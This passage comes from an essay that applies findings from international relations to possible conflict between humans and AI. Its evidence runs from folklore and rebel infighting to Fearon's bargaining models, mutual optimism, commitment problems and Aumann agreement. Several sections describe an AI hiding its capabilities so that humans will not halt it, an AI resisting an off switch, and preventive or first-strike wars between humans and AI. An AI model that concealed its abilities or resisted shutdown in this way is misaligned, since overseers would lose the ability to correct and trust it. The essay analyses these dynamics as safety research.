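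D'Amato and Russo (2025), in *Brave Old World*, avoided the problem of recent surveys by using folk tales. The folklorist Yuri Berezkin catalogued about 2,500 motifs (recurring episodes, images and characters) in the oral traditions of 958 ethnic groups. D'Amato and Russo used a text-comparison method to measure how far the motifs of any two groups overlap, then averaged over the groups in each country. They assume the motifs are too old for any modern war to have affected them.

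For conflicts between 1816 and 2010, moving from the first to the third quartile of similarity between two countries' stories is associated with a 34% lower yearly chance of conflict. Angola and Australia, which share few stories, are at the first quartile, and Mexico and Spain, which share many, are at the third. Part of the similarity between Mexico and Spain is due to migration and conquest, so D'Amato and Russo repeated the calculation with only those groups whose ancestral home lies within each country's present borders, and found a 24% lower chance.

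One interpretation is that shared stories reflect long dealings between peoples, which left them with similar expectations about promises, threats and punishment. Negotiators who share such expectations are less likely to misread each other. Countries with similar folklore also form more alliances, trade more, vote more similarly at the UN and more often end their conflicts by negotiation.

D'Amato and Russo tested this reading by grouping the motifs by theme. Similarity in stories about cooperation, betrayal, revenge and reputation was associated with fewer conflicts, while similarity in stories about armies and war made no clear difference. The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because countries that share stories about cooperation nearly always share other stories too, so it may only repeat the finding for folklore as a whole.

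### Why the results differ

| What the two states share | Study | Conflict between them |
|---|---|---|
| Recent common ancestors | Spolaore and Wacziarg; D’Amato and Russo | More |
| Main ethnic group | Gartzke and Gleditsch | More |
| Main language | Gartzke and Gleditsch | More |
| Similar widely spoken languages | Bove and Gokmen | Less |
| Main religion | Gartzke and Gleditsch | Less |
| Closely related religions | Spolaore and Wacziarg | More |
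| Values and national culture | Bove and Gokmen | Less |
| Votes at the UN | Gartzke and Gleditsch | Less |
| Folk tales | D’Amato and Russo | Less |

Bove and Gokmen attribute the disagreement to yes-or-no measures. That may explain why their results for language differ from Gartzke and Gleditsch's, but it doesn't explain why the results for genetic distance, which is also a continuous measure, are the opposite of Bove and Gokmen's.

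The measures more likely capture different things. In their main regressions, D’Amato and Russo found both that countries with similar folk tales fought less and that countries with recent common ancestors fought more. Genetic distance indicates how long ago two populations separated, while folklore reflects how much they exchanged afterwards. India and Pakistan have close ancestry but rather different oral traditions, as do Ethiopia and Somalia, and both pairs have fought repeatedly. Two populations could well inherit a liking for the same kind of land from their common ancestors, whether or not they trust each other to keep a bargain over it.

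If that is right, similar tastes give two states more to compete over, but similar expectations make it easier for them to settle the competition without fighting. The evidence is better for the second claim, because D'Amato and Russo could at least look for alliances and negotiated settlements. Nobody in this literature has measured whether related populations wanted the same land.

Contact could explain much of the ancestry result even if shared tastes played no part. Two-thirds of the raw association disappeared when Spolaore and Wacziarg controlled for geography, and measures of distance and coastline can't fully capture how much contact two peoples have had. But people usually learn each other's folk tales by meeting, so if contact mainly led to quarrels, countries that shared tales should have fought more. They fought less, so contact alone can hardly explain both results, although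 contact that brought trade may have had different effects from contact that brought border disputes.

None of these effects is large compared with the ordinary causes of conflict. In Gartzke and Gleditsch's first model, sharing a border and having a major power in the pair each multiply the odds of a dispute by more than seven, while a common language raises them by half.

### Rebels and militants

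Armed groups in a civil war often say exactly what they want, which makes it easier to tell whether two of them share a goal. The Eritrean Liberation Front and the Eritrean People's Liberation Front both fought for Eritrea's independence from Ethiopia. They also fought each other from 1972 to 1974 and again from 1980, until the People's Front drove its rival into Sudan in 1981. In Sri Lanka, the Tamil Tigers wiped out much of TELO, another Tamil group, in 1986, when both were fighting the government for a separate Tamil state.

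In *Wars Within Wars*, Costantino Pischedda (2018) explains why rebel groups that share an ethnicity are especially likely to fight each other. They look for recruits, food and money in the same communities, so each threatens the other's survival. Each also has more to gain from winning, because it can take over the loser's supporters, who would be of little use to a group from another ethnicity. Rebels fighting the same government still have good reason to put off fighting each other. Pischedda argues that they attack when a rival is weak enough to defeat easily and the government is not pressing them hard, or when they are losing ground to the rival and fear that waiting will make things worse.

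Justin Conrad and colleagues (2021), in *Competition from Within*, make a similar argument about militant groups more widely. Groups that claim to speak for the same ethnic community have to draw on the same limited pool of supporters.

The war in Syria seems at first to contradict this. *Fratricide in Rebel Movements* (Emily Gade, Mohammed Hafez and Michael Gabbay, 2019) maps who fought whom among 30 rebel groups, using hundreds of claims about infighting that rebel groups posted on social media. Groups with distant ideologies clashed more often than groups with similar ones. Groups of unequal size also clashed more than groups of equal size, and sharing a foreign sponsor did not keep groups from fighting.

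However, most of these groups recruited from the same population, Sunni Arabs opposed to President Assad. Comparing them therefore shows the effect of ideology among groups with similar bases of support, whereas Pischedda's argument is about groups whose bases differ. Both can be right, because two groups that depend on the same villages have a reason to fight but may be less likely to act on it if they also agree about what the country should become. The Syrian result comes from one war and depends heavily on the Islamic State, an ideological outlier that fought most of the other groups.

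The Islamic State also fought a group that was close to it in both respects. The Nusra Front began in 2011 as its Syrian branch, and both wanted to replace Assad with a state under Islamic law. They split in 2013 over who was in command, and by 2014 they were at war. In *Fratricidal Rebels* (2020), Hafez examines conflicts between groups of common origin in Algeria, Iraq and Syria. He argues that the more extreme groups turn on their fellow rebels. Some extreme ideologies demand that everyone obey one leader, so two groups at the same extreme may fight even though their ideologies are close.

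In the Eritrean war, the People's Front drove out the Liberation Front with help from the Tigray People's Liberation Front, a group from the neighbouring Ethiopian province. The Tigrayans were not fighting for an independent Eritrea, and they found their recruits and food among their own people. The People's Front therefore fought a group that shared its aim and its base, with help from one that shared neither. This helps to separate the effect of a shared aim from that of a shared base, though one case cannot settle how much each mattered. Agreement about independence was plainly not enough to prevent war between the two Eritrean fronts. Each also wanted to govern afterwards, so only part of what they wanted was impersonal.

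### From states and rebels to AI

None of these studies measures identical terminal goals. Common ancestry is at best a sign of similar tastes, and two governments may vote the same way at the UN for different reasons. Even the political aim that the Eritrean fronts shared was, for many of their members, a means to other things, such as safety or land of their own.

The data are also limited because they cover only human populations. People in the least related countries still need food, water and somewhere to live, so their basic wants differ only slightly. An AI might want far less of what humans need than any human population does, or far more, and a trend estimated among Danes, Papuans and Mbuti is no guide to conflict in those cases.

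The effect of contact, on the other hand, should apply whatever an AI wants. States that have no contact rarely fight, whether or not their preferences are similar. Humans and AI systems already share buildings, power grids and courts, so even an AI with strange goals would be in close contact with people.

An AI's knowledge of human folk tales is not much reason for optimism, because in D'Amato and Russo's account, shared stories matter because they come from centuries of dealings in which each side learned what the other would do. Developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, and the models can retell most of the stories in it. Judged by shared stories alone, an AI would be closer to any human society than most human societies are to each other. But a model can learn from a story that people punish traitors without ever having had a promise to keep, and its knowledge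 of human expectations does not help humans predict what it will do.

The argument about rebels applies more directly to AI, because it depends on what groups live on and much less on what they believe. An AI and a town that draw on the same power station are in roughly the position of the two Eritrean fronts, even if both want the same future. The comparison is weakest for the rebels' largest potential gain, which was enlisting the loser's supporters, because an AI that took a town's electricity would have no obvious use for the townspeople.

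## How competing wants become a fight: failures of bargaining

When an AI and a town both want the last of a power station's electricity, they compete, but they have a good reason not to fight. A fight could wreck the station, the power lines and some of the machines that need the electricity. If the two sides made a deal instead, they would have more to divide, because nothing would have been destroyed.

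In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) says the central puzzle about war is that it is wasteful but still happens. Leaders may expect to gain from a war, but that does not explain why they fight, since a deal could have given both sides more. Hobbes's point that people have no common power over them explains why nothing stops them from fighting, but not why they would choose something so wasteful.

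In Fearon's model, two states must divide something such as territory, and each wants more of it for itself, as Francis and Charles both wanted Milan. The model therefore applies directly to agents with identical self-referring goals.

### The bargaining range

Suppose that sides A and B have one unit of a rival good to divide. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, the winner takes everything, and the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the good. On average, A gets *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and B gets (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Neither will accept less than that in a deal, so A's share can lie anywhere from

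*p*(1 − *d*) to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

These divisions make up the bargaining range. If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from a fight, and both prefer any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to fighting. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range moves to between 0.72 and 0.92. A stronger side can demand more, but the width of the range is always *d*, the amount that peace saves.

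Goldstein's preprint misprints the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is what B expects from fighting. In the first example, this formula would put both limits at 0.4 and leave almost nothing to negotiate. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the correct limit in the equivalent form *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*.

The range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting depends on how much damage a fight does relative to the value of the prize. In one of Fearon's examples, two people have $100 to divide, and each can pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30% of the money. If the prize were worth $400 to both and a fight still cost each of them $20, fighting would be worth $180, and both would insist on at least 45%. The more both sides want the prize, the narrower the range becomes as a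 share of it, but the range never closes. Wanting the same thing, however badly, does not by itself produce a war between two sides who agree about the odds and can trust each other to keep a deal.

Concern for the other side widens the range. If both sides have a concern weight of *w*, each counts part of what the other would lose in a war and minds less about getting a small share. The width of the range becomes *d* × (1 + *w*)/(1 − *w*), until it covers every possible division. In the example with *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, a weight of 0.5 widens the range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.2–0.8. When *w* is 2/3 or more, either side would rather have nothing than fight.

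Fearon concludes that when rational leaders go to war, something must have kept them from finding a deal they both preferred to fighting, or from trusting each other to keep it. He gives most weight to private information and commitment problems, and less to prizes the sides cannot divide.

### When both sides expect to win

Suppose that each side puts its own chance of winning at 0.7. With *d* = 0.2, each expects 0.56 from fighting and refuses anything less. Together they demand 1.12 units when there is only one, so no deal is possible. Mutual optimism of this kind rules out a deal only when the two estimates add up to more than 1.25, because peace saves the fifth of the good that fighting would destroy. Concern for the other side also helps. In this example, an even split is as good as fighting if each side gives the other's payoff a weight of about 0.23.

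If two opponents each put their own chance of winning at 0.7, they cannot both be right. Fearon argues that fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other does not. In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. It was willing to compromise, but it could not persuade the Russians to be less confident. They had no reason to believe a Japanese general who praised his own troops, and explaining his plan of attack might have ruined it.

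A side gets a better deal by seeming stronger or more determined than it is. Since any side would make the same claim, words alone carry little information. A signal that a bluffer would hesitate to send, such as mobilising an army, is more convincing, but it may start the war it was meant to prevent.

A side that knows it is uncertain about its rival's strength may also gamble on a low offer. Suppose humans think an AI is equally likely to have a 0.3 or 0.7 chance of winning a war, and only the AI knows which. With *d* = 0.2, the weaker AI would accept a share of 0.24, and the stronger one would hold out for 0.56. Humans can offer 0.56 and keep 0.44 for certain. If they offer 0.24 instead, a weak AI accepts and leaves them 0.76, while a strong AI fights and leaves them an expected 0.24. The low offer is worth 0.5 on average, more than the safe offer's 0.44, so selfish humans would make it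 and accept an even chance of war. If both sides had a concern weight above about 0.23, humans would do better with the safe offer.

Goldstein expects humans and AI to disagree unusually often about their odds of winning a war. Scores on multiple-choice tests do not translate into chances of victory, and there have been no wars between humans and AI to learn from. Some weapons, such as germs and poison gas, may not harm machines. AI systems also find strategies their designers did not foresee, and they can behave differently outside the settings in which people tested them. The measurement problem is no less pressing now. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

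However, if the outcome of a war is hard to predict, it may be equally hard for both sides, and they might then agree that the odds are about even. Goldstein grants this, but thinks humans and AI would draw different conclusions from the same evidence. He also expects many people to assume that an AI could only ever be a docile tool, and so to put their own chance of victory at 1. With *d* = 0.2, such people would insist on 80% of the good. The AI would accept the remaining 20% only if it put its own chance of winning at 0.25 or less.

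Shared goals do little to correct such mistakes, because knowing what another party wants does not show how strong it is. An AI that shares human goals may still hide its strength. Mohseni models an AI that humans would halt if they knew how capable it was. Whether or not it is aligned, the AI hides its capability if it would lose less by hiding it than it can expect to gain by continuing to operate. An AI that wants fewer people to die might believe that it could save more of them by staying switched on. Its concealment would therefore not prove bad intentions, but humans would still have to bargain without knowing how capable it was.

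### When power is about to shift

Two sides that agree on the odds of winning a war can still fight if both know that the odds will change. Suppose that humans and an AI have one unit of a good to divide in each of two rounds. Humans would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first round but only 0.1 in the second. War destroys a tenth of the good, and whoever wins a first-round war keeps what remains in both rounds.

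| What humans do in round 1 | Humans get in round 1 | Humans get in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| Make peace on the best terms the AI can be trusted to keep | 1 | 0.09 | 1.09 |

The AI can offer humans at most the whole unit in the first round. In the second, it only has to leave them what they could expect from fighting, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Humans would therefore get at most 1.09 from bargaining, less than the 1.44 they could expect from attacking at once. (If humans made the offers in the second round, they could keep 0.19, but their total of 1.19 would still be less than 1.44.)

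Both sides would do better with a deal that gave humans 1.5 units over the two rounds and the AI 0.5 than with a first-round war, from which the AI can expect only 0.36. But to keep that deal, the AI would have to leave humans half of the second unit when it could demand 0.91 and get it without a fight. This is a commitment problem. Fearon emphasises that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, even if it expects no later attack. Some of Germany's leaders were willing to risk war in 1914 partly because Russia was growing stronger and would soon have been able to press its claims in the Balkans much harder.

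Preventing this war takes more concern for the other side than overcoming mutual optimism does. If each side gives the other's gains a weight of *w* relative to its own, the first-round war is worth 1.44 + 0.36*w* to humans. Once *w* passes about 0.47, humans would later rather let the AI have the whole second unit than fight for a one-in-ten chance of winning it. Peace then gives each side one unit, which is worth 1 + *w* to humans. War remains the better choice for them until *w* reaches about 0.69, so humans who counted the AI's gains as two-thirds of their own would still attack.

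The threshold is so high because each unit in this example is worth as much as the last, so an AI with any weight below 1 takes all it can get. If the value of a share is instead its square root, an AI with a weight slightly above 0.6 would choose to leave humans about 0.27 of the second unit, just enough to make peace better than war even for humans who don't care about the AI. But humans would need to know in the first round how much the AI cared about them and how much it would still care in the second.

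Powell gives a more general condition for a long series of rounds in which both sides care about the future nearly as much as the present. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the good, the declining side attacks when the shift in the probability of victory, multiplied by 1 − *d*, is greater than *d*. If *d* is a tenth, a sudden shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough.

Economic growth seldom produces such shifts between states. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such shifts from AI: developers can make models more capable fairly predictably by adding data and computing power, some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, and AI can help build better AI. He notes that sudden shifts are more dangerous than gradual ones because they leave the declining side little time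 to find allies or negotiate.

The example also assumes that a first-round victory settles the second round. Leventoğlu and Slantchev object in *The Armed Peace* (2007) that the usual account does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. Suppose humans won, but somebody rebuilt the AI before the second round, perhaps from a surviving copy. War would then bring humans 0.72 in the first round and 0.09 in the second, a total of 0.81, and they would do better to make peace. A preventive war makes sense only if the victory lasts, which is doubtful when other people could develop the technology again.

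Instead of going to war, humans might halt the transition to a more capable, independent AI and keep the terms they already have. In Mohseni's two-period model, they do this if they expect worse terms after the transition, even when some later division would have left both sides better off. A binding promise from the AI would solve this problem, but the AI may later outthink whoever enforces the promise. Mohseni therefore recommends setting up any such arrangement while humans still have leverage.

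Governments face the same difficulty with each other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries if it were about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. If the adversaries were sure the United States would gain that advantage and use it against them, a credible promise would be very hard to make. If they were less sure, modest reassurances could be enough to prevent them from starting a preventive war.

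### Striking first and giving up power

Surprise attacks create another commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, although each would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Suppose each side would win with probability 0.7 if it struck first, and the good would otherwise be split evenly. With *d* = 0.2, each expects 0.56 from striking first, as in the example of mutual optimism, but here neither side is mistaken. As before, a concern weight of about 0.23 on both sides would remove the temptation to attack.

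*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes the choice between humans and a powerful AI in similar terms. Humans can trust the AI or try to shut it down, and the AI can cooperate or fight. There may be two stable outcomes, one in which neither attacks and one in which both do, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. If the AI has enough to gain from confrontation, only the violent outcome is stable. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars on its own, since European leaders had lived for years with the weapons they used in 1914. But such an advantage narrows the set of deals that either side could trust, which makes other bargaining problems harder to solve.

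Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. Before the Winter War of 1939, Stalin wanted small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Goldstein sees two likely disputes of this kind between humans and AI, over whether an AI may improve itself and whether humans may keep an off switch. Giving an AI a word-for-word copy of a human goal would make both disputes worse, because an AI with the goal "that nobody can switch me off" has a reason to resist the switch, which gives humans a reason to want one.

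Goldstein thinks no obvious compromise is possible, since even limited self-improvement shifts power somewhat. A later model of Fearon's, which Powell discusses, suggests more hope. Each concession in it makes the other side slightly stronger, but the sides never fight as long as small concessions cause only small shifts in power. The weaker side gives up a little at a time because no single concession is worth a war. Powell adds that when war destroys a fixed fraction *d* of the good, a concession is sure to cause a war only if it shifts the probability of victory by at least *d*/(1 − *d*), or about 11 percentage points when *d* is 0.1. Humans could therefore permit self-improvement in small steps without a war, though they might not like the eventual result. An off switch is harder to concede in small steps because it either works or doesn't.

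### When the prize cannot be divided

Some prizes seem to allow no compromise. In 1870, France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne, which only one person could hold. If both sides insist on such a prize, the bargaining range may contain divisions that nobody can put into practice.

Fearon is sceptical that fights break out because a disputed good can't be divided, since the side that gives way can receive money, land or a concession on another issue. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana and Alaska. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to decide who gets a construction contract. Shared tastes can make compensation easier. If an AI and a town want the same site, whichever gives it up can take electricity instead, provided there is electricity to spare and both value it.

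Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If A would win a war with probability *p*, the two sides can instead hold a lottery that gives A the prize with probability *p*. Each side has the same chance of winning as in a war, but nothing is destroyed. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, the lottery is worth 0.5 to each side, while war is worth only 0.4. But the loser of the lottery may still prefer to fight, so the agreement works only if something binds the loser to it.

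The rival brothers in the *Phoenissae* tried a compromise of this kind, agreeing to rule Thebes in alternate years. War began when Eteocles refused to give up the throne after his year. When both sides want to be the only ruler, it is especially hard to satisfy them, because whoever rules first gains the power to cancel the other's turn. Concern for the other side would help by making the loser less willing to fight over the result. An impersonal goal would help even more. If the brothers had only wanted Thebes to have a good king, and had agreed on who that was, they would have had no reason to draw lots for the throne.

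### Focal points and limits on war

Even after bargaining fails, both sides usually gain from keeping the fighting limited. Goldstein represents this as a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to humans and the second is the payoff to the AI.

| | AI fights a limited war | AI fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fight a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
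| Humans fight a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

If both sides hold back, neither has a reason to change, and the same is true if both fight without limits. With these payoffs, a side does better to hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. Concern for the other side makes it less important to guess correctly what that side will do. Once both sides give this concern a weight above 0.5, each does better to hold back whatever the other does.

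The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people use focal points, options that stand out to everyone, to settle on limits. If several people must each name a positive number and win a prize only if all the numbers match, many choose 1. Rivers, coastlines, national borders and the distinction between nuclear weapons and ordinary explosives can serve as stopping places in a war for the same reason. A limit works best when each side can answer a violation in kind, as when a government that bombs another country's cities can expect attacks on its own.

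Goldstein worries that humans and AI would lack such limits. An AI may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in exchange for the AI sparing theirs. Many of its machines may be in human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing people. If the two sides have nothing comparable to protect, even a simple rule like "treat others as they treat you" becomes hard to apply.

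Experiments suggest that language models can find some focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions on which two players succeed only by choosing the same answer without talking. About 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered the same questions in earlier research. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose options in the middle and miss cultural cues. Longer reasoning did not help. When asked instead for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or surpassed the human scores.

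Aharon and colleagues also tested models in a game about a rival good. Two players see the same disks on a board, and each privately assigns every disk to one player or the other. If they agree about a disk, the player they named gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Giving each disk to the closer player is an obvious focal point. The researchers paired the models' choices with choices students had made earlier. With no special instructions, the smaller of two related models averaged about 28 points, and the students paired with it averaged about 19. The larger model also averaged about 28, but the students paired with it averaged 32. Both sides were playing for their own points, so the improvement came from better coordination and did not require the larger model to give up anything.

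Picking the same disks in an experiment is very different from sparing each other's cities in a war. Still, the models got better at finding human focal points when researchers changed one line of the instructions, without giving them any new human wants.

### Similar reasoning and similar wants

Goldstein proposes to reduce the risk of war partly by making AI more like humans. He suggests designing AI systems to analyse data as people do, so that both sides estimate the odds similarly. He also suggests creating focal points through a clear division between civilian and military AIs, physical bodies for AIs, and even a territory for an AI state, perhaps in Antarctica. He does not recommend copying human wants, but readers could easily take "more like humans" to include them, and copying wants would affect bargaining very differently from the changes he proposes.

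Fearon's $100 example shows how reasoning and wants interact. When a fight costs each side $20, a deal is possible even if each side puts its own chance of winning as high as 0.7. If both come to want the prize four times as much, estimates above 0.55 rule out a deal. Similar reasoning brings the two sides' estimates of the odds closer together, while a stronger shared want reduces how much they can disagree and still reach a deal. The safest combination would be an AI that judges evidence much as people do but has little use for what people need. The findings on folklore are consistent with this, since shared expectations seemed to help states settle their disputes.

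Some of Goldstein's proposals would make AI systems easier to deter but also give them more to fight about. He notes that AI systems may not care much about territory, which makes them harder to deter but also leaves less to fight about. Giving an AI land would create a border that both sides could recognise and give humans something to threaten, but the AI would then have a reason to defend its land and perhaps to want more. Giving it a body would have a similar effect if it came to value its own survival. Separating civilian from military AIs is better in this respect, because it creates a limit that both sides can observe without adding to what the AI wants.

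Similar reasoning does not solve the commitment problem in the two-round example, where humans attack because both sides foresee the same shift in power. Better understanding can even make war more likely. Powell points out that after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain became more certain about Hitler's aims and realized it would rather fight him than satisfy him.

Goldstein also suggests building AIs with many different architectures to make it harder for them to act together against humans. That conflicts with his wish for all AIs to reason like humans. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family coordinate much better than unrelated ones because their answers vary less. AIs that all reasoned like humans would be easier for people to bargain with, but they would also agree with one another more easily.

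### Bargaining between AI systems

AI systems may also fight each other, including systems that work for different people. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton's analysis for the Center on Long-Term Risk, classifies the ways rational AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AIs with broadly human abilities) could end up in a conflict that all of them would have preferred to avoid. Two of the causes, private information and the inability to make binding promises, come from Fearon. Clifton adds miscoordination, in which several peaceful outcomes are possible but the AGIs fail to settle on the same one. The classification also includes prizes that the AGIs can neither divide nor award by lottery, and a less likely case in which an agent refuses to cooperate because it fears that someone will punish cooperation.

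AGIs might solve some of these problems better than people can. An AGI could let another inspect a copy of itself, which would be more convincing than a general's word about his army. Two AGIs could also jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. But AGIs might be able to start a war before they can do any of this, and one that stopped to build a more trustworthy successor could fall dangerously behind. Very complex systems might also be unable to check each other fully.

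The power to make binding promises can also cause bargaining to fail. Suppose the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and two AGIs each commit to accepting no less than 0.6 before they learn what the other has done. Each demand is within the range, but together they come to 1.2, more than the whole, and neither AGI can back down. Clifton suggests that AGIs could commit in advance to a second round of bargaining in case their first commitments clash.

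In Clifton's account, what the AGIs want matters mainly through preferences that make conflict more attractive, such as a taste for risk, a refusal to forgive, or spite. In the terms used here, a spiteful agent has a concern weight below 0, because it counts the other side's loss as a gain. With *d* = 0.2, a weight of −0.5 on both sides shrinks the bargaining range from 0.2 to about 0.07, and at −1 the range disappears. Clifton warns that training could produce spite by rewarding AIs for beating their opponents instead of for doing well. AIs could also pick up hostile habits from data about human preferences, including habits those people would not defend. An AI that copied human wants very faithfully might therefore also learn to want revenge.

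## The same goal for the world, but different beliefs

The case for harmony is strongest when humans and an AI fully share an impersonal goal. Suppose both want to save as many lives as possible, count every life equally and want nothing for themselves. Like the AI and the hospital managers in the epidemic, they could still disagree about what each use of a resource would achieve, because they may know different things or draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

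### Teams with scattered information

Economists study agents who share a goal in team theory, which Jacob Marschak began in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) and developed into a book with Roy Radner in 1972. Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different things and may have different information. Team members have no reason to lie to each other or bargain, so the theory deals with who should know what, who should decide what, and which rules each member should follow.

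A team with a shared goal can still do badly when its members know different things. If one relief worker knows which road is open and another knows which village is sick, they may send the medicine to the wrong place unless they can talk.

Talking doesn't always solve the problem either. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong et al., 2026) tested eight language models on problems drawn from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. It either gave one model all the facts a decision required or split them among a team of models that could message each other. On average, the teams' success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower. When the members had to find their facts in the original documents, it fell by another 19.9 points. The models shared a common payoff, so these failures occurred without a conflict of interest. Training the models on the quality of the final decision improved the results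 and changed how they communicated.

Radner's definition of a team requires common beliefs as well as common interests. Humans and an AI with the same goal are not a team in his sense if they would interpret the same facts differently.

### When honest agents must agree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A prior is the set of probabilities a person starts with before receiving any private information. Common knowledge means that each person knows both current probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

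Aumann uses the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Two people initially think every bias equally likely. One tosses the coin and gets heads, so she puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Common knowledge is a stronger condition than it may seem. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states of the world, numbered 1 to 4 here, and an event that occurs in states 1 and 4. Ann learns only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, so she always puts the event's probability at 1/2. Bob learns only whether the state is 4. If it isn't, he puts the probability at 1/3.

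Suppose the true state is 1. Ann can work out that Bob's figure is 1/3, and Bob knows that hers is 1/2. Their figures can still differ because Bob cannot rule out state 3, in which Ann would not know whether his figure was 1/3 or 1. If Bob announces his 1/3, Ann learns that the state is not 4. If the state were 3, her figure would now drop to 0, so when she repeats 1/2, Bob learns that the state is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2 too.

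This works only if the two trust each other's announcements. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions often keep disagreeing, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic errors. Humans and an AI would have more reason for this suspicion than two colleagues, especially if the AI might be hiding what it can do.

A human and an AI are also unlikely to start with the same prior. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) doubts that even two humans would. When two agents share a prior, the number of messages they need to reach approximate agreement does not depend on how many states of the world are possible, but when they don't, Nayebi's upper limit on that number grows in proportion to the number of states. Thirty yes-or-no facts give more than a billion states, so he concludes that reaching agreement this way is impractical for many real tasks.

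*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that agents who try to save time by discussing only what to do can still need arbitrarily many bits of communication to agree on the best action, even in problems that a better method could solve with few. Humans and an AI may therefore have to act while they still disagree.

### Two plans for one stock of supplies

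Suppose a stock of medical supplies can support either plan A or plan B. Humans expect A to save 100 lives and B to save 60. The AI expects A to save 50 and B to save 120. A fight over the supplies would kill 20 people, and both sides think humans would win with probability 0.6.

| Outcome | Lives saved, by the humans' estimate | Lives saved, by the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 50 |
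| Plan B | 60 | 120 |
| Fight, and the winner chooses | 64 | 58 |
| Lottery with the same odds | 84 | 78 |

Humans would rather fight than accept plan B, since 64 is more than 60. The AI would rather fight than accept plan A, since 58 is more than 50. Both preferences hold whenever the humans' chance of winning is between 1/2 and 5/7.

Greater concern for the other side would not help, because both sides already count every life equally (a concern weight of 1). That weight removed every reason to fight when each side wanted energy for itself. It does not do so here, since each side believes it would be fighting for the same people, including those on the other side.

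But the lottery gives each plan the same chance as the fight does, and by both estimates it saves 20 more lives. Disagreement about the plans therefore explains why neither side wants to give way, but not why they would fight. A fight also requires a bargaining failure that prevents a deal, such as a mistake about the odds or a promise that nobody can trust.

A shared goal does not make the promise to honour the lottery easier to trust. If the AI lost, it would expect to save 50 lives by honouring the result and 58 by starting a fight. Humans who lost would also be tempted to fight, since they would expect to save 64 lives that way instead of 60. A person who cares about keeping promises might resist, but an agent that cares only about saving lives has no reason to keep a promise for its own sake. Unless something bound it to the result, such an agent would keep the promise only if breaking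 it would lead to enough deaths later.

The two sides could do better than a lottery by testing the plans. Suppose a test would use a tenth of the supplies and show which plan works better, and suppose the lives saved are proportional to the supplies used. Each side expects the test to prove it right. Even ignoring any lives saved during the test, humans expect the remaining supplies to save 90 lives and the AI expects them to save 108, so both prefer testing to the lottery. A test would not help two people who each want the last loaf for themselves, because no experiment can show which of them should want it less. Some plans are also impossible to test, and others are too urgent to wait for a test. The two sides would also have to agree in advance on what result would settle the matter.

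### What willingness to fight reveals

Under Aumann's conditions, the AI's willingness to lose 20 lives for plan B would be evidence for plan B, because an AI that wanted to save lives would not accept that loss without a good reason. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) applies similar logic to disagreements about who would win a war.

In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die, see only their own result, and decide whether to bet on who has the higher number. The bet takes place only if both agree, and each then pays a small fee. At first, Alice seems to have a good bet if she rolls 4 or more. But Bob would think the same about his own roll, so if he agrees, he must have at least a 4. If Alice has a 4, the best she can hope for is a tie, so she should refuse. Bob can reason the same way, so both need at least a 5. The same reasoning then rules out a 5, and two players who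 each hold a 6 would pay the fee only to tie, so neither should ever agree to play.

Fey and Ramsay conclude that private information alone cannot lead two rational sides to choose war when either could choose a settlement instead. They extend the result to some cases where the sides start from different priors or process information imperfectly.

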